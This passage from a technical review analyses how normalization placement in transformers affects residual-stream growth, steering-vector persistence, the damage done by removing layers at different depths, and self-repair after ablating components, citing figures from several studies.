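Slow dilution in a pre-norm model depends on updates staying about the same length from layer to layer, but training can make later updates much longer. If every update is half as long as the current stream, the stream grows by about 12% each time. The ratio $\|f\|/\|x\|$ is then constant, as it is under post-norm, and the edit's share again falls geometrically. After 12 such updates, the edit keeps 0.26 of its share, only slightly less than with constant-length updates. After 64, it keeps 0.0008, compared with 0.12 for constant-length updates.

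Kim and colleagues measured this growth in their matched models, which had 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through each model and recorded the variance and average magnitude of the stream at every layer. Under post-norm, the variance stayed roughly constant with depth throughout training. Under pre-norm, it grew about linearly with depth in the untrained models and exponentially as training went on. In the sandwich models, it continued to grow roughly linearly with depth. The pattern was the same at all three sizes.

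If the mean is near zero, variance is proportional to squared length, so linear growth in variance corresponds to the accumulating column of the table. An output norm keeps the growth close to linear because its gain sets the length of each update, whatever the sublayer computed. That length can still change during training, as in the sandwich models of Kim and colleagues, where the output gains started at about 1 and drifted by amounts that varied with depth.

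Kan and colleagues derived limits on this growth for trained models. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, they prove only that the stream's average magnitude grows at most exponentially with depth. Without weight decay, they find no bound. For sandwich models, the magnitude grows at most linearly and the variance at most quadratically.

The sandwich bound holds because the output norm limits the length of each update, and the stream grows fastest when all updates point the same way. In the example with updates of length 1, twelve aligned updates give a stream of length 13, and the edit keeps $1/13\approx0.08$ of its share. Even in this worst case, five times as much of the edit survives as under post-norm. The argument uses only the output norm, so it also covers models such as OLMo 2 that normalize only the sublayer outputs. But the bound depends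 on the largest gain in the model, so it is weak if the later layers have much larger gains than the earlier ones.

The stream in a pre-norm model can grow more slowly than Kan and colleagues' exponential upper bound, as it did in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that they trained with a well-tuned weight decay. Everett found that training made the stream grow faster in two smaller GPT-2 models, but mostly in the final blocks. In a model like that, an edit to an early layer would keep most of its share of the stream through most of the network, then lose much of it near the end. Measuring the stream's length at each layer of a given model is therefore safer than inferring it from the placement.

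The edit's share also depends on the direction of the updates. If an update is $g$ times as long as the stream and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the update multiplies the stream's squared length by $1+2cg+g^2$. An update half as long as the stream multiplies the edit's share by 0.89 if it is perpendicular to the stream and by 0.76 if the cosine is 0.5. If the cosine is −0.5, the share rises by a factor of 1.15 because the update cancels part of the stream.

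Kim and colleagues found that the trained pre-norm streams grew fastest but changed direction least from layer to layer. This may be because many updates point partly along the stream, which lengthens it without turning it much. A small change of direction between two layers therefore doesn't show that an edit has kept its share of the stream.

A few very large coordinates, called massive activations, can dominate the length of the residual stream vector in a pre-norm model. An edit can then be small relative to the whole vector but large relative to the ordinary coordinates. Normalization shrinks the edit and the ordinary coordinates together, so a sublayer that depends little on the massive coordinates may still respond strongly to the edit.

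Kan and colleagues multiplied every sublayer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the stream, which made the stream grow much more slowly with depth under either placement. In their largest sandwich model, perplexity also improved slightly, from 19.36 to 18.93. Twelve updates of length 0.1 would leave an edit with 94% of its original share of the stream. If Gemma 4's scalar multiplier acts on the stream itself, a value below 1 would make the edit's share fall faster, because it would shorten the stream and the edit while later updates kept their length.

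### When the sublayers react

In a real model, sublayers read the edited stream, so their outputs change. If the change points in the same direction as the edit, it restores some of what dilution removed. If it points in the opposite direction, it cancels part of the edit. If it is at right angles to the edit, it changes the direction of the total shift in the stream.

The placement determines how strongly later sublayers must write the edit back to keep its share of the stream constant. In the example with updates of length 1, each post-norm sublayer would have to write back 41% of the edit's current size, while the twelfth update to an accumulating stream would need to write back only 4%. A post-norm model can therefore carry information across many layers only if its sublayers keep writing it back, unless training has made their updates much shorter than the stream.

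Everett measures the size of the reaction with a *branch-to-skip ratio*. A small change $\delta$ in the stream before a block becomes $\delta+J\delta$ after it, where the skip path supplies $\delta$ and the matrix $J$ describes how the block's output responds. The ratio compares the overall size of $J$ with that of the identity matrix:

$$r=\frac{\|J\|_F}{\|I\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a small edit in a random direction, $r$ is the typical length of the block's response divided by the length of the edit.

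In untrained pre-norm networks with ReLU and standard initial weights, Everett's formula for the ratio at block $\ell$ reduces to $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$. The first block's response is about 71% as long as the edit, the tenth block's 30% and the hundredth block's 10%. Later blocks respond less because the input norm divides the edit by the length of the stream, which grows with depth. Output norms have a similar effect, but under post-norm the ratio stays at 71% at every depth. A longer stream therefore reduces the dilution of an edit but makes each later sublayer less sensitive to it.

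Although the individual responses shrink, they add up. After 384 blocks, the direct responses of all the blocks together were 2.4 times as long as the original edit under pre-norm and 14 times as long under post-norm. After twelve blocks, the formula already gives 1.5 times under pre-norm and 2.4 times under post-norm. The assumption that sublayers ignore the edit is therefore poor under both placements, and it fails sooner under post-norm.

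A block's response to an edit also triggers responses in later blocks. Everett sorted the effect of a small change in an untrained 48-block pre-norm network by how many feedforward blocks it had passed through, and the largest component had passed through three. When every update was multiplied by $1/\sqrt{48}$, the largest component was the one that had passed through none and stayed on the skip path.

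These figures come from untrained networks without attention. To see what training changes, Everett computed $J$ for the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, both pre-norm, along the stream of a fixed prompt. With random weights, the responses of different blocks were unrelated. After training, the average cosine between the blocks' matrices was 0.18 in Small and 0.15 in Medium, so different blocks responded to the same edit in partly the same way. Their combined response was 1.78 times as large as unrelated blocks would give in Small and 2.23 times as large in Medium, about half of what perfect agreement would give. The measurements do not show whether the shared part of the response restores an edit or opposes it.

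### A steering vector followed through two models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tracked real steering vectors through the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32. Both models are pre-norm, so if later sublayers ignored an added vector, the steered and unsteered residual streams would differ by exactly that vector at every later layer.

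The researchers trained the vectors rather than extracting them from contrasting prompts. In each run, they added one vector, initialized to zero, to the output of one layer and adjusted it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. The rest of the model stayed frozen. They repeated this for every layer and tested the results on six math benchmarks.

Steering with a single vector gave most of the accuracy gain that came from training all the weights. Qwen's average accuracy was 14.3% without steering, between 35% and 40% with one vector for most choices of layer, and 43.8% after full training. Llama's was 11.7% without steering, between 20% and 25% with one vector at any layer but the last, and 26.4% after full training.

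Because vectors at very different depths gave similar accuracy, Sinii and colleagues considered whether an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it moves through the model. At each later layer, they subtracted the unsteered model's activations from the steered model's to get each token's shift. They then measured the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift over the whole dataset. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

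| Vector added at layer 0 of | Similarity one layer later | Lowest similarity | Similarity at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.96 | 0.31, at layer 25 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.24, at layer 11 | 0.57 |

A similarity of 0.31 means that only about a tenth of a typical token's squared shift lies along the common direction. The original vector's direction can't account for much more, because the average shift is already close to the best fit for all tokens. By layer 25, then, the sublayers' reactions must be at least about as long as the vector, and they differ from token to token. The similarities measure only direction, so we can't tell from them whether the reactions cancelled the vector or just grew larger than it.

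The rise near the end shows that the shifts become more alike again before the output. In Qwen, vectors added at any layer except the last produced average shifts at the last layer with pairwise similarities of at least 0.75. The last layer's own vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to these shifts. Edits at different depths thus converged on a common effect on the output. The sublayers probably caused most of this convergence, since the skip path only passes on the vector it receives.

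Sinii and colleagues also compared the shift from an early vector with the vectors they had trained at later layers. In Qwen, the shift from layer 14's vector had a similarity of 0.53 with layer 15's vector, but only 0.11 with layer 20's. In Llama, the figures were 0.29 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that early steering does not simply turn into later steering and that vectors at different layers work through different mechanisms. In support, they trained replacement vectors for layers 14 and 15 at right angles to the originals, and none performed as well.

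That is good evidence against the idea being tested, but weak evidence about how long an edit lasts. If training found different vectors for an early layer and a later one, their similarity would be low even if the early vector had passed through the whole model unchanged. The comparison between tokens is more informative, because the similarity there would have stayed at 1 for an unchanged vector.

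A further experiment measured how much the reactions of attention and the MLP in the last block contribute to accuracy. The vector trained just before Qwen's final block gave 36.9% accuracy. Adding the same vector after the block, where neither attention nor the MLP could react to it, reduced accuracy to about the 29.4% scored by the last layer's own vector. When added between attention and the MLP, the vector kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. The MLP's reaction therefore accounted for part of the gain, and a calculation that followed only the skip path would have left that part out.

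### The weak layers in Qwen

Steering helped little at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen, where the trained vectors reached 20.9% and 21.1%, compared with 35.5% and 38.2% at layers 22 and 25. The gap was smaller with greedy decoding instead of sampling, with 31.4% and 33.4% at layers 23 and 24 and 37.1% and 40.8% at layers 22 and 25.

To locate the problem, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each position between layer 24's MLP and layer 25's MLP. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input norm largely restored accuracy. They conclude that this norm limits the steering vector's effect.

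The norm is clearly involved, but it can't simply be blocking the vector, because the skip path carries the vector around it. If layer 25's successful vector had been added one layer earlier, it would have reached the output of layer 25 at full length, along with any change it caused in what that layer adds to the stream. Either that change would have spoiled the effect, or training missed an equally good vector at layer 24. The norm could make training harder by weakening the signal that passes through it, for instance if the residual stream vector is long there or the gain is small on the relevant coordinates.

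Inserting a vector after the norm may also have worked because it made training easier, not only because it avoided the norm's division. Attention averages the values across positions, using weights that sum to one. Sinii and colleagues show that if the same vector enters the values at every position, attention therefore passes on a fixed linear transformation of it, whatever the weights. A vector inserted after the norm can thus act much like a constant vector added to the residual stream after attention.

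The existing results cannot separate these explanations because each position had a newly trained vector. An experiment that moved a single fixed vector from one side of the norm to the other could do so.

### An additive correction under two placements

None of these experiments steered models that differ only in normalization placement. Kim et al. and Kan et al. trained such models but did not steer them, and Sinii et al. steered only pre-norm models. A direct test would add a vector of the same length relative to the residual stream, at the same depth in each matched model, and measure both the shift and the stream's length at every later layer.

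In a related comparison, Sargolzaei (2026, *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*) changed the architecture instead, giving each attention sublayer a second pass that attends to the difference between the sublayer's input and the first pass's output. A learned gate scales each coordinate of the result, and the sublayer adds it to the first output as a correction. The models were tiny, with four layers and a stream 256 numbers wide, and were trained on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. A slightly wider standard model controlled for the extra parameters.

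| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity, post-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.4 million | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| Wider standard | 8.8 million | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| With the correction | 8.7 million | 67.9 | 84.6 |

The correction lowered perplexity under pre-norm and raised it under post-norm. The wider model improved under both placements, so post-norm models can probably use extra parameters. But the post-norm results come from a single random seed, with training settings carried over from the pre-norm models.

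Sargolzaei attributes the difference to LayerNorm's Jacobian, which only under post-norm acts on the correction as it enters the stream. The Jacobian mixes the coordinates, so the gate can no longer control each one separately.

Other results make this explanation doubtful. LayerNorm removes only two of 256 directions. When Everett removed the corresponding projection from RMSNorm in untrained post-norm networks, the effective rank of the gradient changed by at most 0.4% of the width. Separate control over coordinates also seems to matter little. On an artificial retrieval task, Sargolzaei's models reached 55.6% accuracy with a gate for each coordinate, 56.5% with a single gate for the whole vector and 55.4% with no gate, compared with 48.2% without the correction.

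Division by the normalization scale could still be a cause, although it shrinks the correction and the first output equally. Whatever the cause, the experiment is some evidence that the same additive change can have opposite effects under the two placements. The same may not hold for steering, because these networks learned their corrections together with their other weights, while a steering vector is added to a trained model whose weights never adapted to it.

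## At which depth does removing a layer do the most damage?

A layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. Removing a layer from a pre-norm model subtracts the two vectors it would have added to the residual stream, so the dilution arithmetic for an added vector also applies.

Suppose a model has 12 layers, and so 24 sublayers, and every update is as long as the initial stream and perpendicular to everything before it. In a pre-norm model, where updates accumulate in the stream, each update is 20% as long as the final stream. In a post-norm model, the figure is 71% for the last update, 3% for the tenth from last and 0.02% for the first. If the removal didn't change later sublayers' updates, removing a layer would therefore do equal damage at every depth of a pre-norm model, but far more near the end of a post-norm model.

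Under pre-norm, the reactions of later sublayers make early layers more important. The first update is 71% as long as the stream just after it is added, while the last is 20% as long. Removing an early layer also disturbs more sublayers, because more of them come after it.

### The Mix-LN experiments

Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, found opposite patterns of this kind in trained models. They removed one layer at a time and recorded the change in a benchmark score. They also measured how far $n$ layers turn the stream, using the angular distance

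$$d(x^\ell,x^{\ell+n})=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{x^\ell\cdot x^{\ell+n}}{\|x^\ell\|\,\|x^{\ell+n}\|},$$

where $x^\ell$ is the input to layer $\ell$. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. Li and colleagues averaged it over 256,000 tokens and treated a small distance as a sign that a layer is easy to remove.

The experiments first used two public models, BERT-large and Llama 2 7B, and then two newly trained 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the placement of their normalization layers.

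| Model | Placement | Benchmark | Removal did little damage | Removal did most damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Post-norm | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | Early layers | Deeper layers |
| Llama 2 7B | Pre-norm | MMLU (exam questions) | Deeper layers | Early layers |
| 130M model | Post-norm | ARC-Easy (science questions) | Layers 0–7 | Layers 9–11 |
| 130M model | Pre-norm | ARC-Easy | Most layers after the first | The first layer |

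Removing layer 2 or 3 of BERT-large even raised its score slightly. The angular distances fitted the same pattern and were smallest in the early layers of the post-norm models and the later layers of the pre-norm models.

The small pair of models is the best evidence that placement matters. Both had 12 layers, trained on the same 2.2 billion tokens, and reached almost the same perplexity (26.95 with post-norm and 26.78 with pre-norm), so the reversal can't be due to one model failing to train.

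Unlike removing a pre-norm layer, removing a post-norm layer also takes two normalizations and their learned gains off the skip path. Later layers then receive a stream whose coordinates are scaled differently than in training, which could add to the damage.

Li and colleagues attribute the patterns to gradients. Early post-norm layers have the vanishing gradients that make deep post-norm models hard to train. Under pre-norm, the input norm divides the sublayer's part of the derivative by the standard deviation of the stream. As the stream grows with depth, that part shrinks, and the derivative of the whole layer approaches the identity matrix. On this account, early post-norm layers and late pre-norm layers both learn little.

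Gradient sizes at the start of training fit the explanation in the 130M pair, but this is weak support. The models were trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small change to the weight. The dilution arithmetic also predicts opposite patterns regardless of what the layers have learned.

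### Later layers, later tokens and the current prediction

A benchmark score captures only one effect of removing a layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured several effects separately in Llama 3.1 70B, a pre-norm model, using ten grade-school math problems. They ran each prompt normally, then again with layer $s$ skipped, and let the change spread through the rest of the network. For each later layer $l$, they compared what the layer added to the stream in the two runs:

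$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}.$$

$h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same stream in the altered run. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, and separately measured the change in the output probabilities. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effects only on later tokens.

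Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added, whereas skipping one in the second half changed it little. When the measurement included the current token, skipping a layer in the second half affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one. For later tokens, it had little effect, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens reuse.

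Part of this decline comes from measuring the effect on later tokens. No attention follows the last layer, so skipping that layer at one token has no effect on the computation at later tokens, however important the layer is for the current prediction. This is true wherever the normalization layers are placed. But it can't explain a drop that begins around the middle of the network, because dozens of attention sublayers still follow.

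The experiment also kept the text fixed. During generation, a changed prediction can produce a different token, and that token becomes part of the input for every later prediction. A late layer with no measured effect on later tokens can therefore still change the rest of the answer.

The effect can also depend on which tokens lose the layer. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) set MLP outputs to zero in Gemma 4, a sandwich model that accepts images and text, and measured the loss on 80 answers. The loss was 0.653 with every layer intact.

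| MLPs removed | Tokens affected | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 19–21 | Image | +0.044 |
| Layers 19–21 | Text | +0.678 |
| Layers 4–6 | Image | +0.621 |
| Layer 20 only | Image | −0.058 |

The MLPs of layers 19–21 were almost dispensable at image tokens but essential at text tokens. Removing only layer 20's MLP at image tokens improved the answers on average, while removing it together with its neighbours made them slightly worse. Tests on single layers therefore don't show how many layers a model can lose at once. The experiment covered one model and one task.

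The measured damage also depends on the score. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test changes only if the model's top-ranked option changes, whereas perplexity also rises when the model becomes less confident in the right token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* skipped layers in Llama 3.1 8B, starting with those that changed the direction of the residual stream least. Perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 after two layers were skipped and to 56.1 after eight of the model's 32. Both Llama and OLMo 2 7B, an output-norm model of the same depth, could lose only one layer before perplexity rose by more than 10%. The paper tested only a few numbers of skipped layers, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two models.

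Later layers may also partly compensate for a missing one, in which case the measured damage understates what the layer contributes.

### Is pre-norm the root cause?

Li and colleagues conclude that the wide use of pre-norm is "the root cause of the ineffectiveness of deep layers". Their pair of small models shows that changing the placement can reverse the pattern. To show that pre-norm is the root cause, the same reversal would have to appear in larger models, and late layers would have to stay weak in pre-norm models regardless of what else changes.

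The controlled comparison stops at 130 million parameters because post-norm training failed at larger sizes. At 250 million and 1 billion parameters, post-norm perplexity was above 1,400, compared with about 22 and 19 under pre-norm. Even at 250 million parameters, the pre-norm model scored only 40% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%, so damage could lower the score by only about 15 points before it reached chance. KEEL trains at great depth with normalization on the skip path, but it would be a poor substitute in this test. Its large multiplier gives all updates nearly equal shares of the final stream, so the dilution arithmetic doesn't predict the usual post-norm pattern.

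The comparison of BERT-large with Llama 2 7B covers larger models but does not control for many other differences between them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in training data, activation functions and context length. The models were also tested on different benchmarks and trained on different objectives. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, while Llama predicts the next token.

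Protein language models, which read amino acids instead of words, provide evidence that the training objective may matter. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the layer-skipping method of Csordás and colleagues to 26 such models from seven families. Two families predict the next amino acid, and the other five recover masked or corrupted ones using the amino acids on both sides. For these five, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at masked positions where they had not skipped it.

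In the next-token families, skipping a layer had the least effect late in the network. In the other five families, skipping a layer had little effect in two regions, one early and one late. The effect was smaller in the early region for ESM3, a model trained on protein structure as well as sequence. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3's early layers mainly align the two kinds of data, because its representations of sequence and structure stayed similar through the first 60% of the layers.

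BERT's early layers may therefore be dispensable partly because of its training objective. But the early weak region appeared in the effects on later layers, whereas the effect on the final output generally declined with depth in four of the five families, as in a typical pre-norm language model. Only ESM3 had its weakest effects on the output in the early layers. Siji and colleagues also didn't vary the normalization placement or control for training data across families. The objective can't explain the reversal in the 130M pair, because both models had the same objective.

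Pre-norm language models also differ from one another. Csordás and colleagues found weak late layers in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly than in Llama. In Qwen 3 32B, however, all the layers contributed substantially to the residual stream, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. Since all three Qwen models are pre-norm, pre-norm placement doesn't guarantee that later layers contribute least.

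### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues (2025) named the weakness of late layers in pre-norm models the "curse of depth". *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument that the variance of the stream grows with depth until the stream is much larger than each new update, so deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged.

Late layers become weak only if their updates grow more slowly than the residual stream. Growth in the stream alone isn't enough, because updates can grow just as fast, even when the stream grows exponentially. Csordás and colleagues found that updates do grow more slowly than the stream in part of Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the stream, the updates stayed fairly steady in size through the first half of the model, became much smaller around the middle and grew again in the last few layers.

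Muhtar and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise the same architecture. They replaced each layer with the linear map that best approximated it, and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. By this test, all 12 layers were effective in the shallowest model and 18 of 32 in the deepest. The paper's text gives lower shares, 75% and 53%, but these also fall with depth. Perplexity still improved with depth, from 13.72 to 13.47, so the extra layers helped somewhat. A layer that isn't effective by this test may also perform a necessary linear transformation, in which case removing it could cause serious damage.

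The same study changed how well pre-norm models used their layers without moving the normalization. Stronger weight decay, longer training sequences, keys and values shared between attention heads, and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were all associated with lower variance and more effective layers. The weight decay result is surprising because Csordás and colleagues had suggested that weight decay keeps late layers from growing the large weights they need to match the residual stream.

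### Attempts to use the later layers

Li and colleagues' remedy, Mix-LN, uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. At 1 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 18.18. In a 130-million-parameter model, removing deeper layers did more damage with Mix-LN than with pre-norm, which suggests that those layers contributed more. But Mix-LN inherits some of post-norm's instability, and at 7 billion parameters the researchers had to cut the post-norm share to 6.25% of the layers.

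Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps pre-norm but multiplies the normalization output in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$. This slows the growth of the residual stream, but it can make later updates smaller relative to the stream. Suppose each layer adds one update that is perpendicular to the stream and, without scaling, has the same length as the initial stream. Without scaling, the 32nd update is 18% as long as the stream it joins. With scaling, it is 8% as long, if each sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input. Training could offset this by enlarging the later layers' weights.

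Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found that scaled models concentrated their computation in earlier layers. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and calculated a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by how much skipping each layer affects later tokens. At both sizes, the scaled models had lower depth scores than ordinary pre-norm models. The scaled models also reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer when predictions were read out from intermediate layers.

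Scaling can still help training. Li and colleagues report that it lowered perplexity from 20.62 to 19.57 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. In Kapl and colleagues' larger models, the loss was almost the same with scaling (1.97) as without it (1.96). So a lower loss is not good evidence that the later layers do more.

Kapl and colleagues grew shallow pre-norm models during training by repeatedly inserting copies of their middle layers. Skipping late layers did much more damage in these grown models than in a model trained at full depth from the start. On one reasoning task, the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, while the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18.

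*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and found that pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers but did worse at 512. Sandwich norm and LayerNorm Scaling deteriorated beyond 96 layers, and post-norm diverged at 192 layers and above. Tuning the learning rate separately did not prevent these three failures. Added depth can therefore improve a pre-norm model even if many of its layers could be removed one at a time with little damage.

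### Deleting the output norms from Gemma 3

Controlled layer-removal tests are still missing for sandwich and output-norm models. Li and colleagues trained a sandwich model with 250 million parameters but compared it with pre-norm only on perplexity, which was 23.26 for sandwich and 23.39 for pre-norm.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* ran a different kind of removal test. It kept every layer of three trained Gemma 3 models but replaced the output norms with identity functions, so that each sublayer's raw output entered the stream. It then measured the effective depth of a model with $L$ layers:

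$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac kL\right)\hat\varrho(k)}.$$

Here $\hat\varrho(k)$ is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the stream's representations of many texts at two layers $k$ apart. $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when the representations are the same at every layer, to $L$, when they are all unrelated. A stream that accumulates updates stays similar to its earlier states, so $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can be low even when the layers are useful. Even equal-sized, uncorrelated updates give only $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. The table shows how far each model fell below $2L/(L+1)$, with negative numbers for models above it.

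| Model | With output norms | Without output norms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, norms deleted after training | 2.2% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, norms deleted after training | −17.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, norms deleted after training | −8.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B design, random weights | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 270M design, trained from scratch each way | 41.3% | 40.7% |

In the 12B model, deletion reduced the effective depth from 2.29 to 1.03, almost the minimum, and the representations became nearly the same at every layer. Part of this difference comes from unusually long activations at the first token, which raise the intact model's effective depth. When the researchers scaled every token's activation to the same length before averaging, the intact model was 34.4% below the reference and the model with the deletion was 48.3% below it.

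Training without output norms had almost no effect on this measure. The validation loss was also nearly the same, at 5.06 with the norms and 5.08 without them.

The difference makes sense because an output norm discards the length of the sublayer's raw output, so the training loss does not push that length towards a suitable value. Deleting the norm lets these arbitrary lengths into the stream and removes the gain that set the size of each update. One oversized early update could then dominate the stream and make all later states similar. This would fit the measurements, although they do not identify the cause. A model trained without the norms can learn weights that give its updates workable lengths.

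The deletion test therefore shows how much the trained weights depend on the norms, but not what a model trained without them would be like. The training comparison tests that directly, but only for small models trained on a few hundred million tokens.

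## Does normalization compensate for a component that has been removed?

When researchers remove a component from a transformer, the output often changes less than the component's own contribution would suggest, an effect called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

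Self-repair after a component is removed has two sources. Later sublayers read a changed residual stream, so they add different outputs to it. The removal also changes the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalization layer divides what remains by a different number. This second effect would occur even if every later sublayer repeated its original output.

### The effect of a changed scale

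Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair on the logit of the correct next token, which is the score the unembedding gives that token. They first subtract the average logit, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With the scale frozen, a component's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit. Then

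$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

To isolate the effect of the scale, assume that later sublayers don't react. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ its normalization scale and $u$ the direction that the unembedding reads for the correct token, so that the logit is $r\cdot u/S$. Ablation changes the component's output by $\Delta h$ and the scale to $S'$. The new logit is

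$$\frac{(r+\Delta h)\cdot u}{S'}=\frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}\right),$$

because $\Delta\text{DE}=\Delta h\cdot u/S$. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The second term is the expected drop in the logit, slightly rescaled. The first term arises because the final norm now divides everything else that supports the token by a different number. For example, if the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

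The logit would stay the same if the scale fell by 3.3%, which is the head's share of the original logit (0.5 out of 15). If the scale fell by more than that, removing a helpful head would raise the logit.

But the scale can't change which token ranks first, because it multiplies every logit by the same factor. Suppose a competing token has a logit of 14.8 and the head contributed nothing to it. Removing the head lowers the correct token's logit to 14.5. Rescaling then raises it to 14.79, but also raises the competing token's logit to 15.10. The correct token recovers more than half of its loss but still ranks second.

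### Why the scale usually falls

Write the final stream as $q+h$, where $h$ is the component's output and $q$ is everything else. Setting $h$ to zero reduces the squared length of the stream by

$$\|q+h\|^2-\|q\|^2=2\,q\cdot h+\|h\|^2 .$$

This is positive unless the component points strongly enough against the rest of the stream. If the component is at right angles to the rest and a fifth as long as the whole stream, $S/S'=1.02$, as in the example above.

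Resample ablation instead replaces the component's output with the one it produces on unrelated text. The two outputs usually have similar norms, so if both are orthogonal to the rest of the residual stream, the normalization scale hardly changes. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, which typically has a smaller norm because the parts that vary between inputs partly cancel. Zero ablation should therefore reduce the stream's norm most and resample ablation least.

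Rushing and Nanda's measurements fit this order. They ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a public dataset called The Pile. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so only the final norm and the unembedding come after a head in the last layer. Any self-repair must come from the final norm's scale. They ran the model on a million tokens of The Pile and kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect.

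| Ablation | Tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The scale fell on most tokens even under resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, so their outputs point partly in the same direction. A replacement output from unrelated text lacks this alignment. Choosing the tokens with the largest direct effects strengthens the pattern, and Rushing and Nanda picked this head because it showed the effect well. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

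### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda also estimated the effect for every head in several pre-norm models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final scale. For each token, they divided this remainder by the ablated head's original direct effect and clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. The average over the top 2% of tokens was around 30% in many layers.

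The measurement is therefore a share of the head's *direct effect*. Elsewhere in the paper, Rushing and Nanda describe 30% as a share of *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. For example, a head might contribute 1.0 to the logit and self-repair might restore 0.6, including 0.3 from the scale. The scale would then restore 30% of the direct effect but account for half of the self-repair.

Limiting each ratio to between 0% and 100% also affects the average. If the scale restored 40% of the lost direct effect on half the tokens and increased the loss by 40% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the limited average would be 20% because negative values count as zero. Rushing and Nanda used the limits because a few extreme ratios dominated the average without them, and they treat the result as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise estimate of its size.

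### Later measurements

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the same sources of self-repair on a narrower task. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John at a store, and stops just as John hands a drink to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". Their score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. They zeroed attention heads that retrieve the correct name, sometimes only weakening the last one, until the heads had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The table gives the results for six Pythia models on 2,000 prompts. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

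| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the score | Restored by the scale | Share of the contribution | Share of all self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.120 | 15% | 14% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.045 | 6% | 4% |
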